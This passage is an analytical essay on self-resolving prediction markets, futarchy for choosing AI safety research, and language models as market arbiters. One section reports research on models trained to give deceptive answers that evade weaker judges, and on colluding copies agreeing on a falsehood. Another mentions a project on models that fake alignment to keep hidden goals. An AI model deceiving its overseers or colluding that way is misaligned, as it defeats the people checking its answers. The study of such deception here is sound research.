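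Random stopping doesn't protect the market from a person with many accounts. If the market has a 1 in 102 chance of stopping after each report, an attacker who submits 70 reports in a row has about an even chance of making the last one. She could use that last report to reward a position she took much earlier under another name, and up to 52 of the fake accounts would also collect the flat fee. The proof rules this out by assuming that each trader reports only once, so a real market would need to check identities.

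The sponsor could also place k trusted forecasters at the end. If traders know that these forecasters will be honest, each earlier trader has reason to be honest too. But a sponsor who can find 52 trustworthy and well-informed people has in effect appointed a panel of arbiters, and the traders are predicting its opinion.

A self-resolving market gives every trader some reason to manipulate the price, as Polymarket's side market on the Second Coming did. Outsiders may also want to distort the forecast because it influences a decision. Suppose one of them pushes the price from 30 to 70 percent, and an informed trader still believes the probability is 30 percent. An ordinary market would pay her about 34 dollars on average for pushing the price back. A self-resolving market pays her 34 dollars if the last forecast is 30 percent and takes 34 dollars from her if it is 70 percent. She therefore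 expects to profit from correcting the price only if she thinks the correction is more likely than not to last.

### A beauty contest or a plain question

The economist John Maynard Keynes compared stock markets to a newspaper competition in which readers win by choosing the faces that most other readers choose. A competitor does best by guessing which faces other readers expect most readers to choose, and her own taste hardly matters. Traders in self-resolving markets may likewise guess each other's opinions instead of relying on their own, because they profit from predicting the later price.

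Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams (2018), in *Self-resolving information markets*, propose the "face value" hypothesis, that traders will try to answer the question as asked. Traders who want to predict one another need something they can all see, and the only thing they can count on is the question itself. Each therefore assumes that the others will try to answer it and does the same. UMA makes the same Schelling point argument for its votes. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams add that stock markets have no final event that reveals what each share was worth, yet prices usually respond to news about companies' profits.

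The comparison with stocks leaves out payments that come from outside the market. A company can pay dividends, and a buyer of the company or a liquidator may eventually pay cash for the shares. Someone who thinks a share is too cheap can hold it and collect that money even if other investors never agree. A share in a self-resolving market pays only what a later forecaster decides, so it has no fundamental value in this sense. If its price rises because people expect it to rise further, no outside payment will correct the resulting bubble.

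The proof by Srinivasan and colleagues shows that honest traders have no reason to change their behaviour, and that neither do traders who all repeat 90 percent. Which of these happens depends on what people expect of one another. Keynes's view and the face value hypothesis differ on those expectations, so the proof doesn't settle the dispute.

The hypothesis seems most plausible when the question is clear and the traders are strangers with no stake in the answer. It is less reassuring when one wrong answer is well known, because everybody can see that answer too. On a question of values, such as whether a plan was a mistake, traders might well settle on whichever opinion is respectable at the time.

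### Experiments with urns

Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams tested the hypothesis in July 2017 with six people, four students in England and two professionals in Australia. In each of ten rounds, they randomly assigned three people to a traditional market and three to a self-resolving one. Both groups estimated the share of black balls in the same virtual urn. They learned the colours of the balls in five random samples from the urn, one sample a minute.

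Participants started each round with 1,000 points and traded under Hanson's market scoring rule. The traditional market paid them according to the true share of black balls, and the self-resolving market paid them according to its own closing price. Trading stopped at a random moment between one and two minutes after the last sample, and participants didn't know about this interval. Each person received 10 pounds and could increase this by trading well or lose it all by trading badly.

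The two kinds of market behaved similarly. Their prices were equally volatile, and their closing prices differed by about 14 percentage points on average. The self-resolving markets were more accurate, with an average squared error of 0.012 against 0.033 for the traditional markets. But most of this difference comes from round nine, in which the urn was 28 percent black and the traditional market closed at 72 percent. Without that round, the errors are about 0.013 and 0.014.

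Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams say that ten pairs of markets are too few for statistical conclusions. Afterwards, four of the six participants could clearly explain how the two payment schemes differed. One of the four had traded the same way under both because they couldn't see what else to do. The instructions may have encouraged this by describing the self-resolving market's closing price as the market's judgement of the probability.

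*Self-resolving information markets* (Ahlstrom-Vij, 2020), a follow-up study, again compared traditional and self-resolving markets that were otherwise identical. Price histories were significantly more alike in matched markets than in markets paired at random, and the two types were, on average, practically equal in accuracy.

These results count against the idea that self-resolving markets always turn into guessing games. However, an urn is close to an ideal case because participants keep receiving fresh random evidence, they have no prior opinions about the urn, and no one outside the experiment cares about the price. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams suspect that the slightest sign of manipulation might destroy a convention of answering honestly, and they propose testing this next.

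A seemingly more realistic test would use markets on whether published experiments will replicate, paying traders at the closing price and later comparing that price with the result of a rerun. Accurate prices would prove little by themselves, because traders who expect a rerun may want to be right for the sake of their reputation, and traders who simply answer the question have not shown that they would keep doing so if they could profit from doing otherwise. A better test would add a second market on the same studies that pays according to the rerun, and would bring traders into both markets who have a reason to distort the price.

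### Reciprocal scoring

In 2021, Karger, Monrad, Mellers and Tetlock proposed a version for groups called *reciprocal scoring*. The organiser randomly divides forecasters into groups that work separately. Each group earns more the closer its median forecast is to another group's median. A median is harder for one person to manipulate than the last forecast, and it is often more accurate than most of the individual forecasts.

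Lehmann describes two studies by Karger and colleagues. In the first, 1,284 people recruited online each worked on ten forecasting tasks. The researchers did not pay one group for accuracy, paid a second according to the true outcomes, and told a third that they would earn the most by predicting the forecasts of "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions. The third group was significantly more accurate than the first. It was slightly less accurate than the second, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The second and third groups spent similar amounts of time on the tasks and consulted similar numbers of sources.

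This is the strongest experimental result for paying people by others' forecasts, but the experiment tested an easier arrangement than the one the researchers proposed. The participants had to predict the forecasts of superforecasters, a more skilled group, so the natural approach was to try to answer the question honestly. The superforecasters' pay depended on what really happened, although the participants didn't know that. Two equally skilled groups paid only for predicting each other might behave differently, and Lehmann suspects that experienced forecasters would be better at colluding.

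In the second study, two teams of experienced forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how various policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. Their medians were fairly similar, and both thought some policies would save many more lives than others. Nobody can observe the true effects, so the similarity may mean that both were right or that they had read the same research.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which collected forecasts about threats to humanity's survival, also used reciprocal scoring. The method suits such questions because it can pay people now instead of after a catastrophe. But it pays them for knowing what other forecasters think, so when two groups disagree about a risk, a participant could predict both groups' medians perfectly without knowing which group is right.

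Evidence from related schemes is mixed. Lehmann cites a study of unlikely events by Atanasov and colleagues, in which scoring people against a combination of others' forecasts improved accuracy about as much as scoring them against outcomes. In another study, Court and colleagues paid people for being close to the median forecast of film revenues. They beat random guessing but were much less accurate than when the researchers scored them against real revenues, though that test used different films, which may have been easier to forecast.

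Some of the apparent benefit of such schemes may come from the instructions. The Bayesian truth serum, a relative of peer prediction, asks people for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. Most researchers who tested it didn't explain the formula and told participants only that honesty would earn them the most. In one experiment by Weaver and Prelec, people said they would give 77 percent of their earnings to charity, while those who had to pay gave 44 percent. Among people who had been told that honesty paid, the stated figure was 47 percent. Lehmann concludes that this assurance works well, but that its success is little evidence that the formulas work, since people who trust the researcher would respond the same way to any formula. In a market with real money, traders would soon find out whether the assurance was true.

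### Peer prediction for language models

Developers of language models have a similar problem when a model answers questions that its examiners cannot check. They often have another model judge the answers, but a capable model may be able to fool a weaker judge. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) instead uses peer prediction, which can score answers without knowing the correct ones.

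Several models answer the same question. A separate and possibly much weaker model, called the expert, estimates how likely a second model's answer is, first without seeing the first model's answer and then after reading it. The first model's score is

ln(probability after reading its answer) − ln(probability before).

If reading the first answer raises the expert's estimate from 20 to 50 percent, the score is ln(0.5/0.2), or about 0.92. Qiu and colleagues reason that a model which understands a problem can help the expert predict even a mistaken answer, much as a good teacher can guess where students will go wrong. An evasive or deceptive answer should help less.

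One theorem shows that honesty is an equilibrium if all the models share the same prior, and that no other equilibrium pays any model more on average. A second theorem shows that when models have different priors drawn from one population, honesty is approximately the best choice if the pool of participants and experts is large enough, because a lie that would fool one expert is unlikely to fool them all.

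For their main experiment, Qiu and colleagues combined 37,079 questions from 85 subjects, including mathematics, law and medicine. They first trained Meta's Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then tried to restore its accuracy by training it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the answer in each pair with the higher peer prediction score. Four copies of the 8-billion-parameter model served as participants, one of which was instructed to deceive. The only expert was a model with 135 million parameters, about one sixtieth as many.

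The training recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on the verdicts of a model judge, even one with 7 billion parameters. In separate tests, model judges did worse than random guessing at identifying deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction got better at identifying deceptive models as the size gap grew, and it still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert. Adding more participants and experts improved it further.

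The results show that a scoring system can reward correct answers without having an answer key, at least when most of the answers it compares are honest. In the training experiment, three of the four participants were not trying to deceive, so a truthful answer helped predict the others' answers. If most of the participants had told the same lie, repeating it would probably have predicted those answers better than telling the truth.

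Qiu and colleagues say that their theorems cover a model that deceives alone, but not models that collude. Copies of one model can agree on a falsehood without colluding, because they learned from the same data and are likely to make the same mistakes. A small expert that cannot detect such a mistake would give the copies' answers high scores, because the answers predict one another very well.

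## Choosing research projects by market: value questions settled by proxy measures

When traders in a self-resolving market bet on whether a plan was worthwhile, they may settle on a respectable opinion. An organiser who wants a firmer basis for resolving the market can replace the question with a count, such as how many times other researchers cite a paper. Geodesic, a new AI safety startup, did this in autumn 2025, when it let traders on Manifold choose three research projects.

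The projects were for MARS (Mentorship for Alignment Research Students), a programme of the Cambridge AI Safety Hub. Geodesic's *AI Safety Research Futarchy* (2025) presented nine proposals in three groups, each group with its own mentor or pair of mentors. One proposal was to build a public dataset of safety research tasks, and another was to find out whether an AI model that only pretends to go along with its training keeps its original goals. Geodesic would run the proposal with the best forecast in each group.

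### Five outcomes in place of one judgement

The organisers thought that no single measure could capture the worth of research, so they asked traders to forecast five yes/no outcomes for each proposal:

1. Within six months of the start, the team publishes a post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, and it gains at least 50 upvotes in its first month.
2. If there is a post, it gains at least 150 upvotes in its first month.
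3. Within nine months, the team uploads a paper to arXiv, a public repository.
4. If there is a paper, one of three leading machine learning conferences accepts it within six months of the upload.
5. If there is a paper, it receives at least ten citations within a year of the upload.

Geodesic averaged the five prices for each proposal and chose the proposal with the highest average in each group. It cancelled all bets on the other six proposals, so traders only had to think about what would happen if Geodesic chose the project. Work began on 1 December 2025, so the citation markets may stay open until September 2027.

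The organisers did not say who would judge the outcomes. The creator of a Manifold market normally resolves it, so presumably they would do it themselves. They also had an interest in the results, since JasonB, who answered questions for them, appears to be Jason Brown, who later mentored one of the winning projects. That interest matters less than it would if the judge had to give an opinion, because anyone can look up a post's votes.

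The Manifold user Bolton Bailey pointed out an odd effect of the averaging. Suppose project A has an 80 percent chance of producing a paper, and any paper it produced would have a 50 percent chance of meeting each of the last two measures. Project B has only a 20 percent chance of producing a paper, but that paper would be certain to meet both.

| | Paper | Conference, if there is a paper | Citations, if there is a paper | Sum of prices | Expected number of measures met |
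|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project A | 80% | 50% | 50% | 180 | 1.6 |
| Project B | 20% | 100% | 100% | 220 | 0.6 |

If the two projects are equal on the LessWrong measures, Geodesic would choose B, which will probably produce no paper. The organisers confirmed this and agreed that multiplying the probabilities would make more sense, but they wanted a total that people could work out at a glance. They also thought such cases unlikely because a small team can usually finish a paper in nine months.

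### Vote on values, bet on beliefs

The method is a small version of *futarchy*, a form of government that the economist Robin Hanson proposed. As Hanson, in *Futarchy*, describes it, elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, and betting markets would forecast which policies would raise it. The measure might start from gross domestic product and add health, leisure, inequality and the environment. If W is welfare as officials later measure it, N is a new policy and Q is the status quo, the policy becomes law when the market clearly shows that

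E[W | N] > E[W | Q],

where E[W | N] is the welfare that traders expect if the policy passes. One market forecasts each side, and the organisers cancel the bets in the market whose condition does not come true.

Hanson's slogan is "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". In an interview with Clearer Thinking, he says that democracy combines both people's values and their information, but combines the information badly. He would change only how it combines information. In *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?*, Hanson (2013) adds that people who already recommend policies because statistical studies suggest they will raise GDP should be willing to endorse similar advice from a market.

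According to *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, the measure can include material results and also actions that people consider good or bad in themselves. Hanson would protect it from tampering by having several independent agencies monitor one another. He would use the same measure for nearly all large decisions. In *Response to Suri Re Futarchy*, he reserves specialised measures for small decisions, which surely include choosing three student projects.

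In the MARS experiment, Geodesic chose the five measures and weighted them equally, without any vote on values. It said the measures might not be the best ones. The equal weighting is a value judgement too. It implies, for instance, that a 20-percentage-point higher chance of reaching 50 upvotes makes up for a 20-percentage-point lower chance of getting into a conference.

The economist Tyler Cowen has objected to futarchy because values and beliefs are hard to separate, and the MARS measures support his objection. Someone who picks ten citations as a measure probably values useful research, rather than citations for their own sake, and believes that useful research tends to get cited. Hanson wants markets to test factual claims like that belief, but it became part of the definition of success, so traders could not bet against it.

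### A fashionable project beats a useful one

The organisers wanted to know whether a project was worth doing, but under the citation measure, traders bet on whether ten other papers would cite it within a year. A trader who thought the project was pointless but fashionable enough to be cited that often should still have bought "yes".

Suppose a fashionable project has a 30 percent chance of being worthwhile. It will get ten citations 80 percent of the time if it is worthwhile and 60 percent of the time if it isn't. An obscure project has a 60 percent chance of being worthwhile, but its chances of ten citations are only 50 percent if it is and 10 percent if it isn't. The prices should then be

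0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 66 percent for the fashionable project, and

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 34 percent for the obscure one.

The market would choose the project that is half as likely to be worthwhile, even though every trader is right about the citations and the arbiter counts them perfectly.

A paper can collect citations without doing much good. Ten other papers may cite its result in order to refute it, or the team may cite itself, which the published rules do not exclude. A paper showing that a popular method fails could save other researchers months of work and still get few citations, because those researchers went on to work on something else.

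A commenter on the post raised Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. He worried that rewarding upvotes would encourage people to exploit LessWrong's voting system. JasonB replied that the teams gained nothing extra from upvotes, and that with so few proposals the market was unlikely to pick one that was popular but poor. This is a fair defence of a trial with nine proposals, but picking the highest score favours projects whose scores overstate their worth, even if nobody tries to cheat, and the effect grows with the number of candidates. If a large funder used the same measures every year, researchers would also start writing proposals to suit them.

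A different measure would favour different work. *using forecasts to inform donation decisions* describes forecasts for AI safety charities in which citations and social media engagement do not count. One charity succeeds if a sitting member of parliament signs its campaign statement, and another if a leading AI company or a government institute documents using its tools in an official evaluation. Before making any forecasts, the forecasters left out projects that did not fit these measures, such as those meant to raise public awareness.

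Even a measure in dollars can move for unrelated reasons. The blockchain project Optimism ran a futarchy trial in which traders forecast how much grants would increase the value of users' deposited assets. According to a commenter on *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings*, the forecasts implied an increase of about $239 million, and the actual increase was about $31 million. The commenter added that much of that gain might reflect rising token prices or a falling dollar rather than the grants.

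### What the winners produced

Geodesic's traders chose three projects: the one on hidden goals, called Goal Crystallisation; a study of whether language models can monitor their own internal probabilities; and an attempt to build models that resist generalising from their training.

In *a post mortem for my goal crystallisation project*, a member of the Goal Crystallisation team reports that the team had to shut its project down with "almost no useful findings". The team had trained a model to produce the reasoning of a model that hides its goals, but it had only learned to repeat the expected words. According to the post, the team had also missed a warning. While the mentors were drafting the proposal, other researchers published a paper showing that most models do not behave the way the project needed.

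A trader who had read that paper could have bet against the project, which is how markets are supposed to bring out such knowledge. Either no such trader did, or the price already reflected the paper and the project still looked better than its two rivals. One failure does not show that the forecast was bad, since a project with a 60 percent chance of success fails four times in ten. Nobody can compare the project's result with those of the two proposals it beat, because MARS did not run them and Geodesic cancelled their markets.

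The post mortem appeared on LessWrong. Geodesic's rules require a post with 50 upvotes but don't specify its content, so a popular and candid account of a failed project could meet the first measure if it appeared in time.

A post can also come too early to reveal much, as in the generalisation project. *whack a mole generalisation resistance could be facilitated* began as a memo explaining the research proposal to the MARS team. It mentions promising early results but mostly describes the problem and possible ways to study it. Readers who upvote such a post are mainly judging the idea, which the traders had already judged.

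### Prices that assume the project wins

Cancelling bets on rejected projects creates another problem. Traders forecast how well a project will do *if the organisers choose it*, and that choice may itself be a sign that the project is good.

Suppose project A has a 50 percent chance of success. Project B has an 80 percent chance if its pending pilot study goes well and a 10 percent chance if it goes badly, and the two results are equally likely. Committing to B today would therefore give a 45 percent chance of success. But traders expect the organisers to see the pilot result and choose B only if it is good, so B already trades at 80 percent. An organiser who saw that price and chose B before the result arrived would pick the worse project.

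Critics object that futarchy finds policies that correlate with good outcomes, which may not be the policies that cause them. *futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* traces this objection back to 2015. The blogger Dynomight illustrated it with two coins, and Bolton Bailey turned the example into a real market on Manifold. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* recounts that traders soon pushed one coin up to 90 percent, as the objection predicted.

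Dynomight's remedy is to make some of the choices at random, so that traders can't infer anything from a project being chosen. A commenter suggested this to Geodesic and mentioned that he had run similar markets on his self-experiments. *0.836 Bits of Evidence In Favor of Futarchy* reports on two of those experiments, which somewhat weakens Geodesic's belief that it was the first to choose research this way in public. The organisers decided against random choices, arguing that the market made the decision and that the mentors were trading in it. That is a reasonable answer to one version of the problem, in which organisers act on private knowledge that isn't reflected in the price. But it holds only if the mentors traded on everything they knew, for play money, against projects they might soon have to supervise.

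### Betting on a later panel instead

Geodesic could have kept its original question and had people settle it. A contract might pay if a panel of five researchers agreed in 2031 that the project had been worth doing. The legal scholar Michael Abramowicz developed this idea in his book *Predictocracy*, in which markets forecast how a later decision maker will evaluate a policy. Traders would try to predict the panel's verdict, much as the predictor in Hubinger's design tries to predict a judge's.

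Similar markets already exist on a small scale. LessWrong users vote each year on the best posts from an earlier year, and Accrue's *Manifold Creator* lists markets on whether particular posts will make the top fifty, each with only a handful of traders. Traders have also bet on which projects would be in the top and bottom tenth of a funding round for the blockchain network Filecoin. *Resolving the Filecoin RetroPGF Round 2 Prediction Markets* says that the final allocation of money settled both markets, and that the one on the top projects attracted more trading.

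Looking up votes and citations takes a few minutes, whereas a panel of three reviewers who each spent a day on each of the three chosen projects would use nine days of expert time. That may be more than a slightly better choice among student projects is worth. A larger programme could have the panel judge only a random sample of projects. Kleros' *What the First Foresight Experiment Taught Us About Predicting Clément's Movie Taste* describes this approach for markets on one person's film ratings, where he judged five of 16 films.

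The panel would also take longer than Geodesic's measures, the last of which settles at most 21 months after the research begins. *Quick proposal*, which suggests choosing grants by market, considers a vote five to ten years later on whether each grant deserved funding. By then, people would know whether anyone had used the work, but traders would have to wait years for their money. A panel that met after six months would avoid that wait but might have little evidence besides the upvotes.

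Even counts, which look much clearer than opinions, can be ambiguous, as Geodesic's rules show. The second measure applies "if a LessWrong post is produced", but a clarification cancels that market whenever the first one resolves no. A post with 30 upvotes should therefore settle the second market as no under the measure's own wording but cancel it under the clarification. The clarifications also refer to a sixth outcome that is not on the list. Geodesic could easily fix these slips. Making "worth doing" precise for a panel is harder, because one member may have scientific interest in mind and another the effect on safety. *Quick proposal* warns that a simple vote might be based on "vibes" and miss hidden downsides or benefits.

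A team can easily lobby for upvotes by asking its friends to read a post, and so can a trader with yes shares. JasonB pointed out that traders on the other side have the opposite incentive, and that both websites forbid such manipulation. If someone distorted a measure badly and obviously, the organisers would cancel the market. But this gives a trader who expects to lose a reason to manipulate the votes as obviously as possible, because cancellation returns her stake.

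Unlike a fixed count, a panel can notice that a team begged for votes and ignore those votes. But lobbyists would have only five people to persuade, and the panellists probably know the mentors. Choosing the panellists late and keeping their names secret until the end would help. I expect the count to be better for three student projects and the panel to be worth its cost for a large grant, where a fashionable project that fails would waste a lot of money.

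Geodesic could also combine panel ratings with proxy measures. A panel could rate 50 finished projects without seeing their citations or votes, and the organisers could then check which measures best matched the ratings. This would test whether the proxy tracks a project's value, at least in the panel's opinion, and future markets could go on using the count, which takes less work than a panel.

### What a price on a value claim means

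The price of a contract on upvotes is a forecast of a number on a website, and people who disagree about what makes research valuable can all accept it as that. The price is harder to interpret when a panel has to decide whether the project was worth doing. If that contract trades at 70 cents, the price is a forecast that the panel will say yes, and what it implies about the project depends on what makes a value claim true.

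On one view, the project's worth does not depend on what anybody concludes about it. The best-known argument for this is in Plato's *Euthyphro*, where Socrates asks whether the gods love pious acts because they are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them. Euthyphro accepts the first answer. A panel seems to be in the gods' position. Its members look for reasons to value the project, such as that it revealed a real danger, and those reasons seem to make the project worthwhile whether or not the panel agrees.

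G. E. Moore gave another argument in *Principia Ethica* (1903). Whatever definition of "good" somebody offers, people can still sensibly ask whether the things that fit it are good. He considered the definition "what we desire to desire". He argued that if people can understand that something fits this definition and still wonder whether it is good, then "good" cannot mean "what we desire to desire".

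If Moore is right, every member of the panel could think carefully and still be wrong. The price of 70 cents would then reflect traders' doubts about the panel as well as the project. Nobody can measure the panel's error rates directly, because that would require a list of projects whose true worth is known, and any such list would come from somebody else's judgement.

On the other view, a worthwhile project is simply one that people would approve of under ideal conditions. Roderick Firth, in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), described an observer who knows all the relevant facts, imagines them vividly, is unmoved by personal interest or passion, and is consistent. He based this list on how people already try to settle moral questions. They gather facts, put themselves in others' places and discount the opinions of anyone who stands to gain. He reasoned that if these steps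 improve a moral judgement, an observer who had completed them all would not be mistaken.

In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), David Lewis defended a definition close to the one Moore rejected. He proposed that something is a value if we would desire to desire it once we had imagined it as fully as possible. This explains why values matter to people, which is harder to explain if values have no connection to what anyone would ever want. Lewis could answer Moore that a definition may be correct without being obvious, so people can keep doubting a true one.

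Under this view, a price of 70 cents is still a forecast of the actual panel's verdict, but that verdict is wrong only if it differs from the one the panel would reach with full information, unlimited time and no bias. The organisers could study part of that gap by giving one panel a day for each of 100 projects and a second panel a month for each. If the second panel reversed 20 of the verdicts, traders would have a rough idea of how unreliable a day's thought is compared with a month's. Someone who shares Moore's view can also learn from this experiment, but needs a further reason to believe that longer reflection brings people closer to the truth. For Firth and Lewis, the end point of reflection is the truth by definition, although no panel will ever reach it.

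Lewis accepted that people might value different things even under ideal conditions. One fully informed researcher might care most about understanding how models work, and another about preventing accidents in the next two years. "Was the project worth doing?" would then have a different answer for each, so under Lewis's version a price would mean little unless the contract specified whose reflection counts. Firth assumed that all ideal observers would react alike. If so, his theory avoids this problem.

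Geodesic needed only to rank its proposals, so some of these errors are harmless under either view. If an overly generous panel makes every project's price 10 points too high, the best project still comes first. The ranking goes wrong when the panel favours some kinds of project for bad reasons, for example because its members work on those topics.

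## Language models as arbiters

A language model can read a market's rules and a few news reports in seconds, while a panel of experts may need days to judge each question. The model also has no money in the market. If a platform uses a model as its arbiter, traders have to forecast the model's answer.

### Three models and a vote

In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) tested language models as arbiters on 1,189 Kalshi questions that closed in or after May 2025. For each question, a program collected up to ten web sources published no later than a day after the resolution date. It gave the same sources to OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3.3. (The results tables list GPT-4o instead of GPT-5 nano, so it is unclear which OpenAI model Kota used.) Each model produced a yes or no answer, a confidence score from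 0 to 1 and an explanation.

Kota combined the answers in two ways. In the first, the models answered separately and then voted. In the second, each model also read the other two models' answers and reasons and could change its own answer before the vote.

| Method | Answers that matched Kalshi's |
|---|---|
| Best single model (DeepSeek) | 82.4% |
| Majority vote | 82.9% |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 83.4% |
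| Vote after discussion | 76.1% |

Answering no to every question would have matched 59 percent. The weighted vote beat the best single model by only 12 questions. If the models' mistakes were independent, a majority vote of three models that are each right 82 percent of the time would be right about 91 percent of the time. But the models tended to fail on the same questions. Llama was wrong on 19 percent of all questions, and on 77 percent of those that DeepSeek got wrong.

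Kota blames the poor result after discussion on confident models that talked others out of correct answers, but the counts don't support this. Only 88 of 3,567 individual answers changed during the discussion, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, and a net loss of two answers cannot explain a drop of almost seven points. Most of the drop was present before the discussion began. When all three models agreed in the first round, they were right 80 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent when they agreed in the test without discussion. Something else must have differed between the two tests, perhaps the instructions, so the experiment is weak evidence on whether discussion helps.

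### Mistakes a vote cannot fix

Besides persuasion, Kota describes four types of error. The first is missing evidence. One question was whether the actor Glen Powell would host *Saturday Night Live* that season. He did, but none of the ten sources mentioned it, and all three models answered no.

The second kind of error concerns time. When the models were asked whether the S&P 500 share index had risen above a certain level, they received only old forecasts and treated the lack of later reports as evidence that it had not. The third is invention. One model was asked whether the word "Star" appears in the lyrics of a Taylor Swift album, and it took the question to be about a performer called Star.

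Kota calls the fourth type shared bias. In one example, the question was whether the first budget bill of a certain kind to become law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes. The sources implied cuts of about $825 billion, but all three models answered no because no source confirmed that the bill had become law. A careful person with only those sources might also have answered no, so this case could also count as missing evidence.

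Better searches would prevent some of these errors. The models got only 66 percent of cryptocurrency questions right, compared with 93 percent of sports questions. A program can look up the price of bitcoin more reliably in a database than in news articles. Kota also suggests letting models answer that the evidence is insufficient, which the test did not allow.

### Passing cases to people

When the models split two to one, the majority was right only 58 percent of the time, so Kota proposes sending split votes to people. Unanimous votes might also go to people if the models' average confidence was below 0.91, the median. Kota calculated the effect of this afterwards, and no people took part. The last column below assumes that people would always have been right.

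| Cases passed to people | Share passed on | Accuracy on the rest | Accuracy overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 82.9% | 82.9% |
| Split votes | 17.7% | 88.3% | 90.4% |
| Split or less confident votes | 52.6% | 97.9% | 99.0% |

The system scores 98 percent on the questions it keeps, but to do so it has to hand off more than half of all questions. By comparison, about one in a hundred UMA proposals leads to a dispute. Kota chose the confidence threshold on the same questions used to test it, so it might work less well on new ones.

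Sending only split votes to people would miss most of the errors, because 114 of the 203 wrong majority answers were unanimous. A platform could find some of these by also having people check a random sample of unanimous answers.

### Accurate compared with what?

The "correct" answers in this test are Kalshi's own past verdicts, so accuracy means how often the models agreed with Kalshi's staff. If Kalshi had decided 1 percent of the questions wrongly, the 83.4 percent figure would be off by at most one point. Such mistakes matter more for the 97.9 percent figure. The models disagreed with Kalshi in only 12 of those 563 cases, so a few wrong verdicts would change that error rate considerably.

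The problem is greater when the answers come from UMA's token holders. In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) gave five models 259 disputed Polymarket questions, three times each, and compared each model's majority answer with the final verdict. Agreement ranged from 71 to 90 percent across the models. This test would mark a model wrong for rejecting the false verdict on the Ukrainian mineral deal. The models may also have matched some verdicts because they had read them. The researchers told them to use only information from before the vote, but describe no filter that enforced this.

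Wen and colleagues also asked four models to predict from a market's rules whether traders would dispute it. The best model was right 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A platform therefore can't rely on these models to identify questions that will be disputed before trading starts.

Chainlink, a company that supplies blockchains with outside data, ran a larger test on 1,660 Polymarket questions. Rahman and colleagues report that its system answered 89.3 percent correctly, with 99.7 percent accuracy on sports and 84.3 percent on politics. Kota points out that every question came from a market with more than $100,000 in trading, so the news had probably covered it well. Chainlink also didn't exclude questions whose answers the model might have seen in training. Chainlink's *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development* calls the early results promising but treats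 reliable systems as future work.

### A market that pays for evidence

In these tests, a program had to find the evidence. Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Markets*, would pay traders to supply it. A trader can submit a forecast, evidence or both. The market uses the logarithmic scoring rule, but the constant b shrinks as good evidence accumulates. A trader whose evidence lowers b from b_old to b_new, and who moves the forecast from q_old to q_new, receives

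b_new × ln(q_new) − b_old × ln(q_old).

Suppose the market stands at 50 percent and a trader's evidence lowers b from 100 to 90 dollars. If she leaves the forecast unchanged, she receives 90 × ln(0.5) − 100 × ln(0.5), or 6.93 dollars, whatever the verdict. At a forecast of 90 percent, the same evidence would earn her 3.25 dollars on average, because less uncertainty remains. The sponsor's largest possible loss is still 69.31 dollars.

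An outside event can settle the market in the usual way. If there is none, the market can settle on the evidence itself. In the main example, traders bet on which AI model is better at some task, and each piece of evidence is a test question with its answer. The market closes once it has accepted a fixed number of questions, say 100. Suppose model A gets 80 right and model B gets 60. The market then picks the winner by lottery, in which each model's chance is proportional to

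exp(share of questions right ÷ τ).

The constant τ (tau) sets how random the lottery is. Model A has an 88 percent chance of winning if τ is 0.1, but only a 55 percent chance if τ is 1.

The lottery is there because traders can influence the verdict. Someone who has bet on B would like to hold back questions that only A can answer. Holding them back helps less when the lottery is more random.

### What the theorem guarantees

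Hossain and colleagues prove that when an outside event settles the market, a trader does strictly best by reporting her true forecast and submitting all her evidence. A trader who is completely certain of the outcome is an exception, because she gains nothing from the evidence payment. When the evidence settles the market, they prove only that a trader can gain at most a small amount by withholding evidence, and that the sponsor can make that amount as small as it likes by raising τ.

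Raising τ makes the verdict more random. In a market where b is 100 dollars and a trader holds ten of the 100 test questions, τ has to be about 42 for the bound in the proof to limit her possible gain from withholding them to one dollar. Model A, with 80 right answers to B's 60, then has a 50.1 percent chance of winning. Even if A had answered every question correctly and B none, A's chance would be only 50.6 percent. The bound is conservative, and withholding may be worth much less, but a sponsor who wants the guarantee has to accept a nearly random verdict.

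Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that the verdict becomes less clear-cut, but reply that the sponsor can ignore the lottery and look at the collected questions, which clearly favour A. In that case, the market is a way to buy test questions, and its price is almost no guide to which model is better.

The theorem also assumes that traders already have their evidence and spend nothing to get it, and that they can withhold evidence but not alter or invent it. The calculation covers one trade at a time, so it leaves out someone who already owns shares in B and submits evidence to protect them. Most importantly, the theorem assumes that the language model measures the quality of evidence correctly.

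### The model that checks the evidence

When someone submits evidence, the model accepts it or rejects it as irrelevant, wrong or repetitive. Other traders can then bid for the right to challenge the decision. The winning bidder puts up a stake and writes a counterargument, and the same model decides again. If it reverses its decision, the challenger gets the stake back with a small reward. Otherwise the platform keeps the stake. The person who submitted the evidence puts up no stake, although Hossain and colleagues suggest that requiring one might be useful.

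Hossain and colleagues argue that a trader who knows the model has made a mistake can expect to profit from a challenge. But the challenge succeeds only if the model then corrects its answer. With a stake of $100 and a reward of $20, a challenge is worthwhile only if it has more than an 83 percent chance of success. If the model gets a whole class of evidence wrong, running it again may not help. UMA at least sends a challenged answer to other people. Hossain and colleagues concede that the model is a central point of failure and expect better models to make fewer errors.

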